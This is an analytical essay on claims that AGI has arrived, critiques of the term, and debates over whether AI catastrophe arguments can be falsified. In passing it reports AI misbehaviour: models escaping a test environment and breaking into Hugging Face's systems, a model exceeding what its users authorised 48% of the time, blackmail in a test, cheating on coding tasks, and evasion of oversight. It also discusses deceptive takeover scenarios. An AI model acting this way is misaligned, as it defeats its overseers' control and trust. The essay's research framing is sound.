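METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good goals. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"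 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR could reach this judgement without deciding whether any of the models was an AGI. But a conclusion based on limited capability has to be rechecked with each new model, and it weakens as the models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

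## Claims that AGI has arrived, and calls to drop the term, 2023–2026

Since 2023, several people have claimed that AGI already exists. They were referring to systems of very different ability, from the chatbots of 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, and they did not all mean the same thing by AGI.

### Two claims from 2023

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that people could reasonably regard it as an early, incomplete AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, critics largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. More experiments on GPT-4 would not have settled that disagreement.

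Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim without the hedge later that year. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that they relied on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train these models to predict the next word of a text, but doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Continuing "she left the ice cream in the sun, so it", for example, requires knowing what the sun does to ice cream. Agüera y Arcas argues that once a system has mastered language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. He thinks language models have no such clean division between language and other abilities.

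On this view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, even though they were barely articulate. Because the definition requires only breadth, it is easy to apply but implies very little about what an AGI can achieve. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and should learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything a given model does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

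### The comment in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They concluded that current language models meet a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

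Chen and his co-authors proposed three tiers of evidence rather than a single test, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors thought the best models had reached the first two tiers. They did not think it fair to require the third of a machine, since hardly any people reach it.

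Much of their argument rejects proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a body is unnecessary, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Efficient learning is also unnecessary, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. A system does not have to act on its own initiative either, and they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

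Several philosophers objected to the comment in replies on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table could list a good reply to every possible message, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that how a system produces its answers matters as well as how good they are. Daniel Story noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it a human-centred bias to require physical tasks. The word "almost" in the definition leaves some room to exclude these tasks, but the comment would be clearer if it specified which tasks it excludes.

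A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The distinction makes a large difference to forecasts. An ordinary person has general intelligence, but LEAP's definition of AGI requires outperforming 90% of professionals at nearly everything in every office occupation, which no person could do. Chen and his co-authors could therefore be right about the models of early 2026 without contradicting the LEAP experts whose median date for AGI was 2050.

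If a system like the Oracle, which starts nothing by itself, can count as AGI, then the arrival of AGI completes step 1 of the argument from general intelligence to catastrophe but doesn't support step 3, in which the system pursues goals that differ from what people want. Will Conner, another commenter, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. AGI in his sense would be harder to build and much closer to the system described in step 3.

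### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", but he left users to decide, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

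Brockman was equally vague about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but he admitted that it had not worked out that way.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the launch with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI did not show that Astra meets this definition. Brockman had described AGI more modestly in another interview, which Versolexis transcribed. He expected it to be "jagged", much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

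That description can be checked against OpenAI's own results. AGI Society reports that Astra succeeded on 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Test designers choose hard tasks, so Astra presumably does better on ordinary office work. Still, it failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, so it is not obvious that it can do almost anything on a computer.

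Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His short post, printed in full in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors that trained Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next, but does not define AGI.

Huang had already announced in March that AGI had arrived, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that in August he told investors the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI "for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, because most people would call a system that performs well only at certain tasks narrow AI. Huang's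 announcement about Astra came without a definition or a test, so it adds no evidence beyond Astra's results, though his interest in selling processors does not make him wrong.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much a claim that AGI has arrived can depend on the definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it tests under several families of definition the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only when AGI was defined as good performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on capability levels, a full profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning. The result was unclear under economic definitions because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers.

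One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would now make the efficient-learning verdict less certain. The general result is still believable. "Many tasks" is a much weaker condition than "nearly all tasks", and the comparison with a well-educated adult makes the weaker condition sound stronger than it is.

### Astra and the older tests

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared the model's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and some of the proposals have little in common. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that AI can do acceptably, so a system that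 could do every desk job in the country would score well on it but could still fail the coffee test.

Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Astra was not directly tested on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

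The comparison also includes a list of ten very different tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The bet was about what AI could do by the end of 2027, and both men treated success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to the list when he answered Huang.

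The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of an unfamiliar video game and writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. Three are far harder: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. A system may fail only two of the ten tasks, so it has to succeed at at least one of those three. Almost no human could pass, so the list sets a higher standard than the *Nature* comment, which rejected requiring more of machines than of individual people.

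Its advantage over the September announcements is that a sceptic and an optimist wrote it together, years before anyone knew how the systems would do, so neither can easily complain about the result. Judges will still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-level book.

### One system or everything a company has

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society points out that the proof came from a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The solution therefore supported the claim that AGI had arrived less strongly than it first appeared to.

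So the proof is evidence about OpenAI and only weak evidence about Astra. If AGI means a single system with a wide range of abilities, adding up what several systems have done is a mistake. Suppose a company has ten models, each excellent at a different one of ten abilities and hopeless at the other nine. Together the models cover all ten abilities, but each model is narrow. Mollick made the same mistake when he counted the Metaculus conditions that AI had met.

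However, it is not always obvious where one system ends. If an eleventh program sent each request to the right model and combined the answers, customers might reasonably treat the combination as one general system. Musser notes that language models already call on other programs for tasks they do badly. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers things in its network or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. A sensible rule is to count whatever the developer can use together on one job. Under that rule, OpenAI's unreleased model would count towards an AGI inside OpenAI, but not towards the product that customers received in September.

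The answer matters more for assessing danger than for deciding whether the label applies. Whether AI can replace an accountant depends on what is on sale, but the risk in step 2, in which AI speeds up AI research, depends on everything the company can run internally, including unannounced models. An argument over whether Astra is an AGI could therefore direct attention to the wrong model for assessing that risk.

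### Goalposts that move both ways

People who say AGI has arrived often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. Musser describes how researchers used to do this, redrawing the boundary between people and machines whenever machines succeeded at something such as chess or Go. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Chen likewise thinks that critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

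Raising the standard is sometimes justified. People once thought a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess at the level of a world champion. Then Deep Blue did it and could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test and that replacing it was right. Raising the standard becomes suspicious when critics replace every test as soon as a machine passes it and can't say what was wrong with the old one.

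The opposite charge is that companies lower the standard for AGI until their latest product meets it. OpenAI's 2018 charter set a demanding standard, and in 2026 the company's president called AGI a spiritual concept. Siegler took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. The timing was at least convenient for OpenAI, because the end of the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft meant that it could now talk about AGI without affecting anyone's rights.

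Both charges can be true, since different people are moving the goalposts in each direction. A reader can check either charge by comparing what someone demands now with what they wrote before the system existed. Marcus and Brundage can pass that check. Brockman does less well, because Astra's published results do not show that it meets either the charter's definition or his own description of an AI that can do almost any task on a computer.

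### A vague destination

One reply is that AGI did not need a precise definition until recently. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared working towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A family can leave Chicago without choosing between Oakland and San Jose, because most of the route is the same, and has to choose only when it is nearly there.

Travellers start to discuss the exact address when they believe they are close, and this comparison explains why the argument about definitions has become so heated. But heated argument is not good evidence that AGI is close, because heavy publicity about AI could make people believe it is close whether or not that was true.

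The comparison also assumes that everyone is heading for roughly the same place. This was a fair assumption for much of the past decade, since larger and better language models brought nearly every kind of AGI closer. It is less safe now, because a system that learns as efficiently as a person, one that can do most paid work and one that can break into any network might arrive years apart and need different research. Someone preparing for the network attacks could waste a lot of time by waiting for the efficient learner.

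### The case for dropping the term

Some critics think the term "AGI" does harm even if AGI itself is far off. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition of AGI can be purely technical. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if using it both describes something and judges it. "Healthy" is one example, and they think "intelligent" is another, because anyone who measures intelligence must first decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having.

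Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors point to hidden values in particular definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which implies that other work, such as looking after one's own children, matters less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although a test of making coffee is no harder to run than a test of writing essays. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, which reflects a very particular view of what intelligence is for. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors accept that a definition can include values, but they want those values stated openly and many more people to have a say in choosing them.

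A later paper goes further. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that talk of AGI makes six problems, or "traps", worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: a claim about AGI can be so vague that no experiment could refute it.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what matters as a technical matter. Legg and Hutter's formula is one of the paper's examples.
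- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides what researchers aim for, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out other communities and academic disciplines.

They recommend replacing the single goal with several specific ones, pursuing more than one approach, and involving more people in the choice. They also think the ARC tests encourage researchers to chase scores, regardless of what Chollet intended.

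The trap about bad science is the most relevant to disputes over risk, and the record since 2023 supports it. The *Sparks* paper, the *Nature* comment and the announcements about Astra all led to arguments that further experiments could not settle. The point about hidden values is true but matters less here. People's values determine whether it is better for an AI to do accounting or childcare, but not whether it can copy itself out of a data centre.

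In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the origins of the goal of building AGI. They trace the goal to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Such a history can explain why rich people fund AGI and is a good reason to ask who chose the goal. It can't show that AGI is impossible or harmless, because an idea with a bad origin may still be correct.

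Their engineering argument, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat, is better. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Inspectors can check a bridge's maximum load, for example, but nobody can do the same for a machine that is supposed to work at any task in any environment. This is a serious objection to building such machines, but dropping the term would not answer it, because Astra would be just as hard to test under another name.

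In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the promise of AGI attracts billions in investment and public spending while helping companies avoid accountability for what they do now. As an example, they cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's suggestion that AI's carbon emissions need not worry us because AGI will solve climate change. They also say such promises encouraged the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a 2025 spending bill.

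Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that these promises last so long because they are almost impossible to check. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when a product fails to do what its makers said, but investors can go on believing a promise to transform civilisation at some unstated time. He contrasts such technologies with narrowly defined ones such as insulin, where a failure would be obvious and hard to recover from.

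This is a good account of how a vague word can make a claim hard to disprove, but the word may still refer to something real. A company can exaggerate to raise money and also build something very powerful. In 2025, Hanna and Bender described chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words. AI has since proved major theorems and completed long software projects, so that description is no longer a useful guide to what these systems can do, even if it is accurate about part of their training.

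### Preparing without an agreed definition

The best defence of the term is that people often have to prepare for things they can't define. A town can build a flood wall without deciding how much water makes a flood. Protecting models from theft, learning to monitor AI agents and planning for the loss of office jobs would be worthwhile under most definitions of AGI. The term has also helped people notice that these problems might arrive together.

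But someone still has to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and the term "AGI" doesn't help with that. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. Fried explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. In contrast, Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived triggered no precautions.

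*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that public bodies should control the definition of AGI, but accepts that research on how systems behave can continue without the label. The label is needed only where a law, contract or announcement depends on AGI itself. This division seems right. People can keep using "AGI" for the general direction of AI development, as long as no safeguard has to wait until they agree that AGI has arrived.

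### If AGI is already here

If Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI arrived by 2023, the people who warned about AGI might seem to have been wrong, because humanity has not lost control of its future.

Whether this follows depends on what they warned about. Imagine someone who gives equal odds to two views. According to the first, chatbots like those of 2023 had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within three years. According to the second, they had no chance of doing so. After three years without a catastrophe, the probability of the first view should fall to

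$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$$

If the first view instead holds that the danger begins only with a machine that can out-plan the rest of civilisation, both views predict three quiet years after the chatbots of 2023, and the probability stays at 0.5.

The best-known warnings were of the second kind. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, and Carlsmith's argument requires a system that outperforms the best humans at something that brings real power. A chatbot that could discuss any subject fairly well met neither condition. Both writers had published their conditions before 2023, so they did not change what their warnings meant afterward to escape the evidence.

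The quiet years do count against some other ideas, such as the expectation that broad ability by itself would start an intelligence explosion within months. Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not expect that. But if AGI arrived with Astra, there have been only three months for anything to go wrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what its users had authorised. Times of Oman reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The break-in was an example of AI exceeding its instructions to complete a task, which is part of what steps 3 and 4 describe. But it was far from a catastrophe, and it does not show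 that the models had lasting goals of their own. Astra's better result is encouraging, although OpenAI also found the model harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

The same reasoning applies to the promised benefits of AGI. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said AGI was coming very soon, with superintelligence to follow, and called it the beginning of a golden age. If Astra is AGI, the golden age is not yet visible in the growth figures. Son could fairly answer that the benefits will take time or that they depend on superintelligence. People who warned about catastrophe can just as fairly say the same about the harms.

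## Whether the case for catastrophe can be falsified, 2008–2026

If people who warn of catastrophe can always answer that the danger begins later, critics can fairly ask what would prove them wrong. Critics have asked Yudkowsky this since his 2008 debate with Hanson, when he defined self-improvement in a way that no economic history could test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the strongest recent case that such warnings are unfalsifiable, in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published that year.

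Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote the essay as founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. If governments accepted the book's argument and stopped AI development, Mechanize would have no business. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check their account of the book, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong.

### The charge

As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, the book's central claim is that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book compares training with evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and developers similarly can't predict what a trained AI will want.

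Barnett and his co-authors agree that demanding a murderous superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They ask only that a theory about how training works predict something about systems that developers have already trained. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". This standard seems right. An engineer who thinks that a new kind of steel will make very long bridges collapse should expect to find cracks in shorter ones, or be able to explain why the weakness appears only in long ones.

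They also object that the book's theory explains events only after they happen. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that systems this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, the two men said their theory had always been compatible with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. The essay replies that one could raise the same doubt about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the many possible motives for sharing food include poisoning everybody. The comparison is of limited help because people trust the colleague after knowing many others, hardly any of whom were poisoners. And if a company fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be little evidence of generosity. But the objection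 about training applies mainly to what an AI has practised. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and its behaviour there is better evidence.

### "Before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason for discounting today's systems. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide AI development into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals, and "after", when a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the "after" period.

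There may well be a point at which AI could defeat humanity, and nobody could correct a mistake made beyond it. But the distinction between systems before and after that point becomes a definitional move when it is used to put every safe system in the class whose behaviour doesn't count as evidence. Suppose a model works in hospitals, banks and power stations for five years and behaves perfectly. It could not have killed everyone, so it falls before the point, and its record is treated as weak evidence about systems beyond it. A model ten times as capable that behaves equally well also falls before the point unless someone can show that it would have won a fight against humanity, and the only certain way to learn that is for it to attack and succeed.

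The line alone does not imply that lessons from one side fail on the other. The book's defenders argue that the lessons would fail because an AI that wants to take over but knows it would lose has every reason to behave well for now. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether models behave worse when they believe that nobody is watching or that a takeover attempt would work, and whether the difference grows as models improve. A growing difference would support the book, while a shrinking one would be weaker evidence against it, since a very good deceiver would also show no difference.

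Barnett and his co-authors reply that there is no sharp line. Microsoft is harder to switch off and control than a simple tool, yet it can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. The example exposes a fault in the definition of "before", which combines two kinds of weakness. A system could be strong enough to resist correction and still be far too weak to kill everyone.

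Even if AI progress is gradual, there would still be a first try, because some system would be the first that could win against humanity. Gradual progress would make that system more similar to its predecessor, so lessons from the predecessor would be more likely to hold. How much more likely depends on whether the last small increase in capability changes which actions benefit the system.

### Does today's misbehaviour count?

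Yudkowsky and Soares also offer evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human failings and are rare.

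Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien. One reply on LessWrong suggested the fixation on spirals that some chatbots had developed. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more important point that the distinction between alien and human preferences may not matter, because a person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous as a superintelligence.

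Evidence can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against the theory. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

where $H$ is the theory and $E$ is the evidence. Suppose someone thinks the theory of alien drives has a 50% chance of being right and is 80% sure that chatbots will misbehave. If misbehaviour would raise the theory's probability to 60%, good behaviour would have to lower it to 10%, because 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Another LessWrong reader doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of the six things had happened. If that is true, the list illustrates their theory but doesn't support it.

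To count as evidence for the catastrophe case, misbehaviour also has to be something that the rival theory did not expect. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that researchers knew about AI systems gaming their rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards a goal but not penalised for heading away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew this work could have predicted that chatbots would cheat on coding tasks, whether or not they expected a catastrophe.

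### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Barnett had made a shorter version of the charge earlier, in a comment on the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May of that year. He complained that MIRI's researchers seemed to put the chance of doom above 80% but rarely predicted anything unusual that would happen first. He himself put the chance below 20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that falsifiability is symmetric between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict the same events until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other, and it makes no sense to call only one of them unfalsifiable. Someone must have other reasons to prefer the theory of safety, such as how plausible it seemed at the start.

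Another commenter, Martin Randall, disagreed. He argued that the prediction that Jesus will return has no deadline, so a day without his return cannot refute it, but his return tomorrow would refute the prediction that he never will. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence against one. Randall also imagined one theory that the sky is not green and another that it could be any colour. A green sky would refute only the first.

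The two positions are more compatible than they seemed. Suppose the flexible theory gives a green sky a 50% chance and the strict theory gives it none. If the sky is not green, the odds double in favour of the strict theory, and if it is green, the strict theory is refuted. Kokotajlo is right that evidence against one theory counts equally for its rival. But Randall is also right that the strict theory was at much greater risk of being refuted and gains some support from passing the test.

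Few AI pessimists or optimists wrote down how likely they thought friendly, capable chatbots were, so it is hard to say how much today's chatbots support either side. If pessimists in 2015 had given such chatbots a 50% chance and optimists had given them 90%, today's chatbots would favour the optimists by 1.8 to 1. If both had said 90%, the chatbots would favour neither side.

Kokotajlo also found the charge unfair because of its history. As he told it, MIRI said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone. Others denied both claims, then accepted the first as evidence piled up and called the second unfalsifiable. The pessimists deserve credit for predicting AGI, but so does Kurzweil, who also expected human-level machines and was much more hopeful about them. Being right about the arrival of AGI is therefore no reason to prefer either view of what follows.

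Barnett exempted Kokotajlo from the charge because Kokotajlo had made many detailed predictions. Kokotajlo later helped grade his own forecasts in *AI 2027*. So someone can expect a catastrophe and still make many claims that others can check.

### Endpoints without paths

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer to his complaint is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without predicting any of the moves.

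In both examples the confidence comes from experience. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of similar atoms decay, and chess programs have beaten people many thousands of times. There is no record of earlier superintelligences. Barnett also complained that the chess comparison assumes the points in dispute, namely that there is a contest between two sides, that the machine wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

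A good theory of how something will end usually implies something about what happens along the way, even when the path is uncertain. A climate scientist who predicts the temperature in 2100 also expects 2070 to be warmer than today, despite being unable to predict next month's weather. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope to see it. If a theory gives an 80% chance of doom but nothing comparable to look for beforehand, it is hard to see what its confidence rests on, though the theory may still be true.

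### Models too simple to contain the danger

The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone could in principle be tested by building one. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that we should not run that test unless we are already confident that the claim is false. Eating a strange mushroom would show whether it is deadly, but a chemist can test it for known poisons instead. Kovarik and his co-authors ask whether we could similarly use theory to evaluate the claim without building a superintelligence, and they are pessimistic.

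"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" (2024) examines what kind of model could test an argument for Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that an AI given almost any goal people could write down would wipe out humanity if it pursued that goal far enough. The hypothesis is named after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

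They explain the method with an example. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved. A very crude model could be enough to check Bob's argument, but even a precise one is no use unless the Moon moves in it.

Kovarik and colleagues go through the argument for extinction in the same way:

| Step in the argument | What a model needs | An example that lacks it |
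|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Human concerns that are not built-in labels | A game with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
| An AI can take almost anything apart for resources | A world whose parts can change | An online conference venue with inert furniture |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
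| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | People to persuade, a way to copy itself, restrictions it can tamper with, or surprises for its designer | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

To answer rigorously, experts would also have to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it was nearly the best. They can do this for some kinds of poker but not for the real world, and everything in the middle column makes it harder to do. A model simple enough to solve may therefore leave out what the argument is about, while a realistic experiment may need an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Kovarik and his co-authors conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

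They show that a good model would be difficult to build, not that it is impossible, and they suggest splitting the problem into parts that researchers can study separately. Their hypothesis concerns goals pursued "to the extreme", so it could be true even if no real machine ever pursues a goal that hard.

If their conclusion is right, we would lack a formal demonstration whether or not the danger was real, so the lack of one is not evidence of either safety or danger. Someone who starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of extinction has no reason here to raise or lower it, and someone who claims 80% needs support from elsewhere.

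### Optimistic claims that nothing could refute

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, observing problems and fixing them. As evidence, they cite how much more controllable GPT models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But it isn't clear what would refute this expectation either, since a model that behaves well shows that the method has worked, and one that causes an accident gives developers a problem to learn from. Only an accident that nobody could recover from would settle the matter, for them or for Yudkowsky and Soares.

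Optimists could make a riskier prediction, such as that once developers fix a fault it will stay fixed in the next model, or that no serious harm will occur without a milder version of it appearing first. People could check either prediction with every release.

The prediction that AI progress will be gradual can be just as hard to falsify. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano, who held this view, whether a sudden run of successes in mathematics would count against it. Yudkowsky worried that Christiano could always say afterwards that the improvement was to be expected because the models had become a hundred times larger.

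Others can dismiss any success by saying that it was not real intelligence. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the site Manifold, one commenter cited Apple researchers who had concluded that language models only match patterns and can't reason mathematically. That conclusion may have been reasonable given their experiments, but someone who would also call a correct proof of a new theorem "pattern matching" is no longer making a claim about what AI can do.

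Pessimists have a similar complaint about experiments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that when researchers demonstrate deceptive behaviour, people dismiss the set-up as artificial, even though it was meant only to show that such behaviour is possible.

### Looking for something to bet on

It is awkward to bet on the end of the world, because the winner can't collect. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. In the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, two commenters considered a bet in which the pessimist would receive $1,000 immediately and return $2,000 around 2035, adjusted for the growth of investments. In general, if the pessimist has to return $m$ times the money, the bet is attractive when the chance of never having to care about repaying is greater than

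$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

For $m = 2$, that is 50%. But the pessimist in this case explained that money would lose its value if everyone died *or* if AI made everyone extremely rich. The bet would therefore measure how strongly someone expected upheaval of either kind, rather than catastrophe alone.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an earlier test in a series of written discussions in late 2021. In the part that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published about prototypes and betting, Rob Bensinger questioned the idea that innovations almost always have a small impact. Some undiscovered algorithm might match human scientists without enormous computing power. Nobody could check in 2021 whether one existed, so Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a disagreement they could test sooner.

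Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect the salaries either, and expected the $10 trillion only after people had faced the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on growth, but it was hard to define what would count as a win for Yudkowsky. Christiano suggested a year of 50% growth straight after a year of less than 10%, though this would leave Yudkowsky little time to use his winnings.

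### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal at it within the normal time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he identified with a rule that usually picked problem six. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

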